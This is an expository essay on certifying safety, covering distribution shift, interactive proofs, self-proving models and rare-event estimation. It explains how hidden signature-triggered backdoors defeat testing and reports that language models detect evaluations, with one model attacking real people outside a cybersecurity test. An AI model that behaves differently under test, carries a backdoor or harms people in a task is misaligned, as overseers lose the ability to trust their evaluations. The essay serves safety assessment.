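Suppose a certificate guarantees a failure rate of at most ε under test conditions. Two rules limit how much worse the rate can be when the system meets a different mix of situations in use. If no set of situations becomes more than k times as likely, the failure rate is at most kε. With k at 10, a guarantee of one in a million becomes one in 100,000, which is often tolerable. This rule gives no useful limit if some situations had no chance of appearing in the test, because k is then infinite. The second rule still applies in that case. If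 the probability of any set of situations changes by at most δ, the failure rate is at most ε + δ. Four more days of heatwave a year is a shift of about 1%. If nothing else is known about those days, the guaranteed failure rate rises from one in a million to about 1%, and having certified such a low ε makes almost no difference.

Changing the system has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had completed its 69 million miles in one city and was about to move to another, or to receive new software. If the assessor is 99% confident that the change does not make the car less safe, the car must drive about 19 million more miles to support the same claim. At 80% confidence, it must drive 170 million, more than twice the original test, because a one in five chance that the evidence from the first city does not carry over makes that evidence much weaker.

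A proof that no permitted disturbance causes a failure still holds if the probabilities of disturbances change, as long as the disturbances stay within the permitted limits. A sound bound on the probability of failure depends on those probabilities and can become false when they change. The important difference here is therefore between claims about every case and claims about a distribution, and some proofs establish only claims about a distribution.

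### When someone chooses the inputs

An adversary is an extreme case of distribution shift. In the backlog example, a competitor who controls the arrival of jobs can guarantee that the backlog reaches 20 by sending twenty jobs in a row, although the chance of failure is about one in a million according to both the proof and the simulations.

An attacker can succeed with less control than that. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, and an attacker can recognise such an answer automatically. A million random prompts give a 63% chance of finding at least one, and the attacker can then share or reuse the prompt that produced it. An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually need fewer attempts. The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested show how quickly such a search can succeed.

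In the worst case, someone has planted the failure deliberately. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor in a classifier, such as one that approves loans, so that no feasible amount of testing will reveal it. Their construction uses a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds to the network a small circuit that checks whether the least significant digits of the input form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the network gives whatever answer the supplier wants. Otherwise, its output is unchanged. The supplier can therefore get any loan approved by changing the application in ways too small to notice.

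If random digits form a valid signature with probability 2^−128, a tester would need more than 10^38 random inputs to expect to trigger the backdoor once. A cleverer search doesn't help, because finding an input that triggers it amounts to forging a signature. A statistical certificate that the network almost never fails on random applications would therefore be true, even though the supplier could make the network fail at will.

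Someone who could inspect the weights might notice the added circuit. But for one simple training method, Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that even someone with all the weights and training data cannot detect. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, and the second does not cover how developers train large language models.

A sound verifier would never certify the backdoored network as safe on all inputs, because that claim is false. It would probably run out of time without finding the trigger. The buyer could not tell from this whether the network was backdoored or one of the many harmless networks that are too hard to verify, but they would not have a misleading certificate. A buyer who insists on a proof is protected but will also reject many honest suppliers.

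### When the system can recognise a test

A system can also undermine a test by behaving differently during it, which does not take much intelligence. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. More runs of the same laboratory test would have made the certified result more precise, but regulators still would not have learned how much the cars polluted on the road.

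Language models can often detect when a situation looks artificial. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

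The finding shows that testers cannot assume the model treats their tests as ordinary use. Suppose 1,000 test runs produce no failures, which would normally support a failure rate of at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the model behaved well in 960 of those runs only because it treated them as tests, the other 40 are the only evidence of how it behaves in what it treats as ordinary use. At the same confidence level, those 40 runs support only a weaker limit of 7.2%, and only if they resemble real use.

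But the 96% does not show that this happened, because a model might behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. The figure also does not show that the model can tell tests from real use, since it might suspect a test just as often in ordinary conversations. To estimate how much this weakens a certificate, testers need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use and how much the suspicion changes its behavior.

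Evidence on the second point is thin. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a separate measurement by Anthropic. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and in 43% of audit transcripts they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. This measurement is closer to what a tester needs, but cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

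It is not obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it believes that nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside a cybersecurity test. When they recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. This belief can therefore make a model behave worse. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

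Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects it is being tested, because that suspicion could explain the behaviour. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its assessment.

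### Where a sampling bound is enough

A defender of statistical certificates can accept all of this and reply that many systems face no adversary, operate in a stable environment and cannot recognise a test. If the test cases come independently from the distribution of real use, the bound is valid. It requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor access to the system's internals, and it holds in 100 dimensions as well as in two.

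For such systems, the worst case may also be the wrong thing to ask about, since any useful aircraft can crash and a backlog of jobs can always grow by twenty in a row. The owner wants to know how often this will happen, and a random sample measures that directly. The large violation that sampling could miss in a millionth of the space does little harm if the system enters that part of the space once in a million runs and the owner can tolerate one failure in a million.

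The required reliability is often modest, too. Zhao and colleagues mention vehicles that work only on farms or industrial sites. Showing at most one failure per 1,000 miles takes about 3,000 failure-free miles with ordinary statistics, and fewer than 1,000 with strong prior evidence. Littlewood and Strigini, whose work helped show the limits of testing, observe that human surgery is quite prone to failure, so a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk to patients.

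This reply is correct, and it makes a proof unnecessary for a good many machines. But its conditions are demanding, and the test results cannot confirm that they hold. A controller for car chargers comes fairly close to meeting them, because nobody controls the weather, operators have years of demand records, and a simulator can send the controller the same signals as the real grid. The operators would still have to watch for changes in demand and address the risk of hacking separately. A public chatbot is much further from meeting the conditions, because some users try to break its safeguards, people keep finding new uses for it, and the model may respond differently when its input looks like a test.

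## Randomised checks that hold for every input

A statistical certificate uses randomly drawn test cases to represent the environment, so it depends on how well those cases match real use. Randomness comes closest to replacing proof in a different procedure, where the developer first commits to a claim and the verifier then chooses at random how to check it. For some kinds of claim, mathematicians have proved that such a check catches any false claim with high probability, whatever the input and however clever the developer.

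### Checking a matrix product with coin flips

Multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the school method takes n³ multiplications, which is a trillion for n = 10,000. Suppose a supplier has done this work and claims that A times B equals C. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check such a claim without repeating the work. The verifier fills a column r with n random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and checks whether this equals C times r.

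If the claim is true, the answers always agree. If it is false, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some column j. The matching entry of Dr is d·r_j plus a sum that does not involve r_j. At most one of the two possible values of r_j makes that total 0, so each round detects the error with probability at least 1/2. A false claim passes 40 independent rounds with probability at most 2^−40, or about 10^−12.

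Each round of Freivalds's check takes 3n² multiplications, so 40 rounds take 12 billion. With that many multiplications, an auditor could instead recompute 1.2 million of the 100 million entries of C, chosen at random. If a single entry is wrong, this audit misses it with probability 98.8%, so it supports only the claim that few entries are wrong. Freivalds's check supports the claim that none are, because each round adds up about half the entries of every row, and one wrong entry anywhere changes the result half the time.

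Most safety tests cannot use this method because no theorem guarantees that an unsafe controller fails in half of its simulated runs. In the earlier example, the backlog reaches 20 in only about one run in a million.

| | Samples of the environment | The verifier's coins |
|---|---|---|
| What varies at random | The situation the system meets | The check the verifier makes |
| Main assumption | Tests have the same distribution as real use | The prover cannot predict the coins |
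| What a pass supports | Failures are rare | The claim is true |
| Price of more assurance | 100 times the runs for an ε 100 times lower | One more round halves the error bound |

Both probabilities can appear in one result. "In the modelled grid, the frequency leaves its band in a given year with probability at most 1 in 10,000" is a statement about a calculation, so a verifier could accept it after a randomised check with an error of 10^−12. That error is the chance that the check accepts the statement if it is false, and is separate from the 1 in 10,000 bound on the grid's risk.

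The order of events matters. A supplier who knows all 40 columns in advance can easily construct a false C that passes every round.

### Questioning a prover

Freivalds's verifier needs only C from the supplier. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, the verifier also asks an untrusted prover questions. The protocol must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with a small probability called the soundness error.

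The sum-check protocol, from 1990, uses a short dialogue to check a claim about an enormous number of cases. Suppose a machine has n on/off switches, and a formula g equals 1 for unsafe combinations and 0 for safe ones. The formula uses only addition and multiplication, so it also has a value when a switch is set to another number, such as 5. The prover claims that g adds up to 0 over all 2^n combinations, which would mean that none is unsafe. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p larger than 2^n.

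1. The prover leaves the first switch as an unknown X, adds up g over all settings of the other switches, and sends the resulting polynomial s(X).
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total, then sends a random number r₁ below p.
3. The prover must now show that the sum with the first switch set to r₁ equals s(r₁). The two parties repeat the procedure for each remaining switch.
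4. After n rounds, every switch has a number. The verifier evaluates g once at those numbers and compares the result with the last value the prover committed to.

A prover that makes a false claim must send false polynomials to support it. Let g = x₁x₂, so that the machine is unsafe when both switches are on, and let p = 101. The true total is 1, but the prover claims 0. The honest polynomial is X, but its total is 1, so the prover sends the constant 0 instead. The verifier draws the random number 5. The true sum is now 5, but the prover is committed to 0 and sends the constant 0 again. The verifier draws 7, computes 5 × 7 = 35, and rejects because this does not match the prover's 0. A false polynomial goes undetected in a round only if it agrees with the true one at the random number. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 numbers, so the verifier accepts the false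 claim with probability at most 2/101 over the two rounds. For 300 switches and polynomials of degree up to 10, the soundness error is below 10^−86 if p is large enough.

The verifier checks a sum over 2^300 combinations in 300 rounds, but the prover has to compute that sum. Interactive proofs therefore move the curse of dimensionality from the verifier to the prover.

*Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) restates the result that interactive proofs cover exactly PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes verifying ReLU networks. Some safe networks probably have no written proof of manageable length, but a sufficiently powerful prover could convince a verifier of their safety through a dialogue.

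To make this practical, Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum in 2008 developed doubly efficient proofs, in which the prover does little more than the original computation. These would suit the cell-by-cell check of a neural certificate, which computers can run largely in parallel. A regulator would not have to repeat the check or read a huge record of it. However, the developer would still have to check 2.4 × 10^20 cells in twelve dimensions.

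### Models that prove their answers

The prover can be a neural network. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand and prove it sound, so for any model and any input, it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, its soundness error. The model's success rate at giving correct answers and convincing the verifier, called verifiability, is an average over a distribution of inputs. If a model gives an accepted proof with probability β over that distribution, its answers are correct with probability at least β − s.

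They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and a proof consists of the numbers 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 18 divides both inputs. The equation implies that any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides 18, so none can exceed 18.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, using three methods:

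- In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of accepted proofs.
- In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. The model must already succeed now and then, so this follows transcript learning.
- In annotated transcript learning, the examples also include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the two numbers in the proof.

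| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Training with verifier feedback took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. The annotated models proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than the examples had shown, so they were not just replaying the steps of the algorithm.

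The best model fails to produce an accepted proof for about 4% of inputs, but its user never accepts a wrong answer. The plain model is right more often, but its user cannot tell which answers are wrong. The 4% figure comes from 1,000 random test pairs and could rise with a different mix of inputs, but the verifier's soundness would not change.

The verifier in the experiment used no randomness. The proof is a single message, and the soundness error is 0. The results show that a network can learn to write certificates, but they are little evidence that it could correctly answer a verifier's questions over hundreds of rounds. Each task also needs its own model. Amit and colleagues regard the now common practice of training language models on automatically checked rewards as an application of their method. Many of those checks compare an answer with a stored solution or run a few tests, which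 gives no soundness on new inputs.

### Which safety claims are precise enough

Classical interactive proofs apply to claims about a precisely defined computation. Several claims from guaranteed safe AI qualify, such as "no permitted sequence of inputs takes this circuit into a forbidden state" or "this barrier function meets its conditions in every cell". *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker (a program that explores a design's possible states) whose results are certified interactively.

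*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) lists two other kinds of claim. A proof of inference shows that an output came from a given model, and a proof of learning shows that a developer trained a model on certain data. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, so Freivalds's check is useful for proofs of inference. Such a proof could show a regulator that a company ran the model it had certified, but it would not show that the output was safe.

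Claims that depend on human judgement are harder to check. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat the human as an oracle, meaning a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. They cite a 2025 proof that no interactive proof system works for all computations with an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all. One response is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 and in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. This requires the systems to be equally capable and one of them to be truthful.

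Chen and colleagues need only one prover if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small share of the human's answers change. If the result tolerates changes to 1% of the answers, one of their protocols needs on the order of 100 human answers, however many the full computation would use. This suits questions such as whether most of a contract is well drafted. Many safety claims have the same form as "no passage is dangerous", which isn't robust because a single changed answer reverses it.

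Chen and colleagues also quote the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that an interactive proof result must work with oracles to be relevant to AI safety. This requirement is too strong for the proposals of Dalrymple and colleagues, who want a written specification to replace case-by-case human judgement. It does apply to chatbots, because nobody has managed to define their harmful answers by a formula. A further problem is that human verifiers make mistakes, whereas the classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

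### When soundness rests on cryptography

A dialogue convinces only the verifier who takes part in it, and the prover has to be available. Cryptographers avoid this by producing a succinct argument, a short file that anyone can check. The prover first rewrites the proof in a redundant form that a verifier can check by reading a few random bits. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that any proof can be rewritten this way, and that the new proof is longer but not exponentially longer. The prover then computes a hash of the new proof, a short fingerprint that makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns this fingerprint into the "random" positions that the prover has to reveal. This step is the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, and *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that its security depends on computational hardness.

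A prover working alone can also keep varying the file until a false claim passes. If each attempt passes with probability 2^−40, this takes about a trillion attempts on average, which a data centre can manage. An error probability that is negligible when the verifier makes its random choices live is therefore too large here, and designers usually aim for 2^−128.

Even then, false proofs exist, and security depends on how hard they are to find. Chen and colleagues call this computational soundness. The sum-check protocol has statistical soundness, which holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

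The difference became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US agency NIST, which should withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected schemes, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular proof system is affected. Some of the shortest succinct arguments rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break anyway. Others need only a secure hash function and look like the better choice, although the companies did not say that these are unaffected.

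A design meant to resist quantum computers can have other weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production systems.

A computationally sound argument assumes that the prover cannot break the cryptography. This assumption is less safe when the prover is an advanced AI system, because AI models are becoming good at breaking cryptography. A regulator who distrusts the AI system should therefore prefer a live protocol with statistical soundness where one is practical.

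### Is such evidence as good as a proof?

Philosophers have debated this question mainly through a test for prime numbers that Michael Rabin published in 1980, building on work by Gary Miller. To test a number n, a computer picks smaller numbers at random and checks whether each is a "witness", a number with an easily tested property that no number has if n is prime. Rabin proved that if n is composite (not prime), more than three quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses, so the probability that n passes k of these checks is below 1/4^k. For example, 91 is composite (7 × 13), and 72 of the 90 smaller numbers are witnesses.

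This bound applies to the chance that a composite number passes, not the chance that a number which passed is composite. Only about one in 1,150 odd numbers with 1,000 digits is prime. If a randomly chosen one passes five rounds, the bound alone still allows roughly even odds that it is composite. After 40 rounds, those odds are at most about 1 in 10^21. A regulator who expects most submissions to be false can likewise compensate by requiring a few more rounds.

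Don Fallis argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good reason related to knowledge or truth to reject such evidence, since they accept proofs with gaps and proofs too long for anyone to check alone. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), he adds that Rabin's test can be more reliable than trial division, which proves that n is prime by trying every possible divisor up to √n, because trial division takes far more steps and each is a chance to make a mistake. He also quotes the computer scientist David Harel, who accepted very probable answers for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival" but not for mathematical truth. Harel was joking, but his distinction favours randomised checks in safety work, which is concerned with survival.

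Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, grants that such tests can be highly reliable but argues that they are not transferable. A proof is transferable if a competent expert can become convinced by considering its steps alone, without trusting the author. Readers of a published run of Rabin's test have to trust the author, because they cannot tell whether the numbers were chosen at random. A dishonest author could present the 18 non-witnesses of 91 as a random selection. Readers would calculate that a composite number passes 18 random rounds with probability below 1 in 68 billion, and wrongly conclude that 91 is prime.

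Jackson (2009) replies in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that readers can run the test themselves. On this view, the author's list of random numbers is only a historical report, and the mathematical content is the claim and a method for checking it. Readers of an ordinary proof also fill in gaps in their own ways. Easwaran had already answered this suggestion, arguing that rerunning a test produces new evidence and does not transfer the old argument. Scientists call this reproducibility, and Easwaran leaves open whether mathematicians should settle for it.

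Hamami objects on different grounds in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*. If someone could know that n is prime because it passed Rabin's test, they could deduce that the next number drawn will not be a witness. But this resembles claiming to know, before the draw, that a lottery ticket will lose, and most philosophers deny that odds alone can give such knowledge.

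Hamami's argument may explain why journals demand proofs, but a regulator has to decide whether to approve a system. An error probability of 10^−12 is low enough for that decision, whether or not the result counts as knowledge. Easwaran's point matters more in practice, because regulators usually receive evidence from the company that benefits from it.

### Passing a certificate to a regulator

Suppose a developer sends a regulator a matrix calculation that supports a safety certificate, along with a log of 40 successful rounds of Freivalds's check. The regulator can't rely on the log alone, because the developer could have picked column vectors that miss an error. A complete formal proof wouldn't require the regulator to trust the developer, because the regulator could run a proof-checker on it.

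Jackson's remedy is for the regulator to run the check with its own random bits, which takes only 12 billion multiplications. Generating those bits also needs care, since Fallis pointed out in a 2000 paper listed on PhilArchive that randomised algorithms are not really random in practice. A court or a foreign regulator would then have to trust the first regulator's random bits or run the check again.

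One check can convince everyone if its randomness is public. Easwaran considers a fixed public list of "random" numbers but notes that an author might choose a claim to suit the list. The developer should therefore publish the exact claim first and draw the random numbers from a later public event. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris suggest using values such as lottery results (*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, 2026). The regulator should also record every claim a developer registers, so that the developer can't register many versions and show only the one that passed.

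One lottery draw is not random enough, however. The UK's Lotto draws six numbers out of 59, which gives about 45 million possible outcomes. Suppose software expands the result into 40 columns of 10,000 bits. A developer could work out the columns for 249 outcomes in advance and solve for an error that all 9,960 of them miss. The false claim would then have about a 1 in 180,000 chance of passing, instead of 1 in a trillion. Combining two independent draws would reduce this attack's chance of success to below 1 in a trillion.

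The Fiat–Shamir heuristic also makes the evidence transferable, as long as everyone trusts the cryptography.

None of these remedies supplies data about the world. Couteau and colleagues study an auditor who wants to confirm a model's failure rate, for example to within one percentage point. The model's owner labels a sample of conversations, on the order of 10,000, and the auditor rechecks a few hundred labels at random. If the owner has falsified 1% of the labels, 300 rechecks have only a 5% chance of missing it. The auditor also needs far fewer cases when a program generates them from random seeds. But if the cases must come from real use, Couteau and colleagues prove that no dialogue between the auditor and the owner can substantially reduce the number of fresh samples the auditor needs, at least for failure rates that are not close to 0% or 100%.

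The auditor also has to know where those samples came from. A developer who submits records of 5,000 days of grid operation may have left out days with failures. A cryptographic argument can prove that the developer counted the failures in the file correctly, but it cannot prove that the file is complete, so the regulator has to collect the records itself or trust whoever did.

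## Estimating failure rates from a network's internal structure

Someone who has a network's weights can also try to calculate how often it will fail. Such a calculation is weaker than a proof, but it does not assume that tested inputs are representative of untested ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has been developing this approach since 2022. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates it with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. Suppose each condition holds for one random input in a million, and the network's structure shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Measuring the three conditions separately takes roughly 3 million samples, whereas sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10^18.

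The reduction in samples depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If someone has proved that they are, the samples support a statistical certificate. For example, if each of the three conditions occurred three times in 3 million samples, the Clopper–Pearson method limits the probability of a catastrophe to about 3 × 10^−17, with 95% confidence. Without a proof, one input in a billion might trigger all three conditions at once. Catastrophes would then be a billion times more common than the 10^−18 estimated by multiplying the observed rates, but each condition would be only 0.1% more common, a difference too small to detect with 3 million samples.

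ARC wants such estimates mainly because a model may behave well until it detects a particular situation. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that misbehaves only once it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it newspapers with false dates, but a capable model might detect the inconsistencies. An analyst who found three neurons that each check a different detail could estimate how often all three would fire together, without writing a newspaper that fools the model.

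### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced the heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. Further arguments can change the guess, whereas no further argument can invalidate a correct proof. The estimator starts from the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as independent unless there is an argument that they are not. Mathematicians already reason this way about unproved conjectures. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) mentions that Terence Tao used the presumption to explain why the ABC conjecture in number theory should be true.

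A small circuit shows how the presumption can mislead. A plant has two cooling pumps that share a mains supply, and each pump has its own backup battery. A pump stops if the mains supply fails and its battery is flat, and the plant overheats if both pumps stop. The mains failure and the two flat batteries are independent faults, each with probability 1 in 1,000.

Mean propagation works through the circuit gate by gate, storing only the probability that each signal is on and treating the inputs to each gate as independent. Each pump stops with probability 10^−3 × 10^−3 = 10^−6, so the estimated probability that both stop is 10^−12. But the plant overheats whenever all three faults occur, which has probability 10^−9. The estimate is 1,000 times too low because the pumps share a mains supply, so their failures are not independent.

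Covariance propagation also stores how each pair of signals varies together. For the two pumps, the covariance is

10^−3 × 10^−3 × (10^−3 − 10^−6) = 10^−9 − 10^−12.

Adding this to the earlier estimate of 10^−12 gives exactly 10^−9.

Tracking only the covariances between pairs of signals can still give a wrong estimate. Let x and y be independent signals, each on with probability 1/2, and let z be on when exactly one of them is on. Any two of the three signals are independent, so covariance propagation estimates the probability that all three are on as 1/8, when it is actually 0. Correcting the error requires the third-order cumulant, which measures how three quantities vary together beyond what their pairs account for, and is −1/8 here. A layer of 256 neurons has about 33,000 pairs, 2.8 million triples and 175 million sets of four, so an estimator has to leave out cumulants above some order.

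Covariance propagation treats the activations of each layer in a neural network as normally distributed. It calculates how the next layer changes that distribution, then replaces the result with a new normal distribution. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls such methods deduction–projection estimators, because they alternate between an exact step and a simplification that keeps the description from growing.

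The simplification can cause the largest errors in estimates of rare events. In the backlog example, each step has mean −1/3 and variance 8/9. An estimator that kept only these two numbers and treated the backlog as a normally distributed random drift would put the chance of ever reaching 20 at e^−15, or 1 in 3.3 million. The true chance is 1 in 1,048,576, about three times as high. If the unsafe level were 100, the estimate would be almost 300 times too low. These errors occur even though the mean and variance are exact, because those two numbers mostly describe ordinary runs.

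### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a good enough understanding of a network should let an algorithm estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does. Let M be the network, θ its parameters, x a random input and c a random context, which can stand for the question asked about the network. According to the matching sampling principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of θ's. For any number of samples N, three conditions hold:

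1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run M on N inputs.
2. Averaged over contexts, the squared error of G is no larger than that of N random samples: E_c[(G − E_x M(c, x))²] ≤ E_c[Var_x M(c, x)] / N.
3. G is mechanistic.

The contexts prevent the trivial solution of putting the answer in the explanation. The explanation is a string for an algorithm to use, and people may not be able to understand it.

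"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC uses it for estimates derived from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network with n-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs the estimator tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, because it has no argument that the other inputs also give 1. If the network always outputs 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why, and ARC believes a short one exists.

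The principle guarantees less about safety than it might appear to, because it allows an estimate of 0 for exactly the events that are too rare to sample. An event with probability p has variance p(1−p), so an estimate of 0 satisfies the error condition whenever p is at most 1/(N+1). ARC expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit, but this is not part of the conjecture.

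ARC also doesn't require anyone to be able to check the explanation, so the explanation is not a certificate. In one version of the principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using a similar amount of computation. Requiring a checkable explanation would mean multiplying the estimator's allowed time by the number of parameters, which is a trillion for a model the size of Kimi K2. ARC does not expect that to be practical. Hilton adds that an estimator may need advice that points out a backdoor. The dishonest supplier in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues would have no reason to provide that advice.

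### Tests on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a model's top prediction would be a particular token when the input was a random string of tokens, such as Python code fragments or Spanish words. The chosen tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, based on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually find no examples.

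Their main white-box method, which uses the network's internals, splits the final activation from each run into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a part containing everything else. It treats the two as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. A sorting trick avoids examining them one at a time.

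The white-box method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than two forms of importance sampling. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many were 0. Nobody could make this adjustment for an event whose true probability is unknown.

ARC remains interested in white-box methods because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a particular 256-bit output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimate of 2^−256 for that output's probability.

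*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) used the same test but scored the estimates without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens. The white-box method avoided zeros but overestimated the probability of rare events, because its two parts are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

Their own method approaches the rare event in stages. It samples activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them and repeats. If one in ten passes each of nine stages, the estimate is 10^−9. This method beat all the earlier ones on the one- and four-layer models, and tied with the older white-box method on the two-layer model, by a measure that treats over- and underestimates about equally. When the measure penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older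 white-box method did better because it tends to overestimate.

The new method draws its activations from a distribution fitted to real ones. For some tokens, the fit missed the tail and the estimates were far too low. Some sampled activations may also not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu say their technique is "not a formal safety-certification method".

### Networks with random weights

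ARC has since turned to simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. They used cumulants to estimate the average output without running the network. They proved that, for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU networks.

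Measured in arithmetic operations, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling on networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient on those with four. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling. In a rare-event test on the four-layer networks, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which that many samples would usually miss.

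ARC then set up a public contest to improve on these methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that the methods break down as networks get deeper, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The first main phase used 32-layer networks. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's August 2026 review of the published entries, showed refined forms of sampling ahead. In one comparison, propagating only means and covariances gave a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling. The gain from a third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32, and a fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. One reason is that errors in the estimated mean carry over from layer to layer without shrinking, so they accumulate.

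Several teams used ARC-style calculations to make their sampling more efficient, for example by identifying neurons that are always on or always off. It is unclear from the published entries which approach is best at this depth, because the leading teams had squared errors about a hundred times lower and published nothing about their methods.

Trained networks are even harder than random ones, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares to the base case of a proof by induction. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that stops at third order will miss them, just as covariance propagation missed the link between x, y and z. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained, but had not solved even that case.

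### Compact proofs

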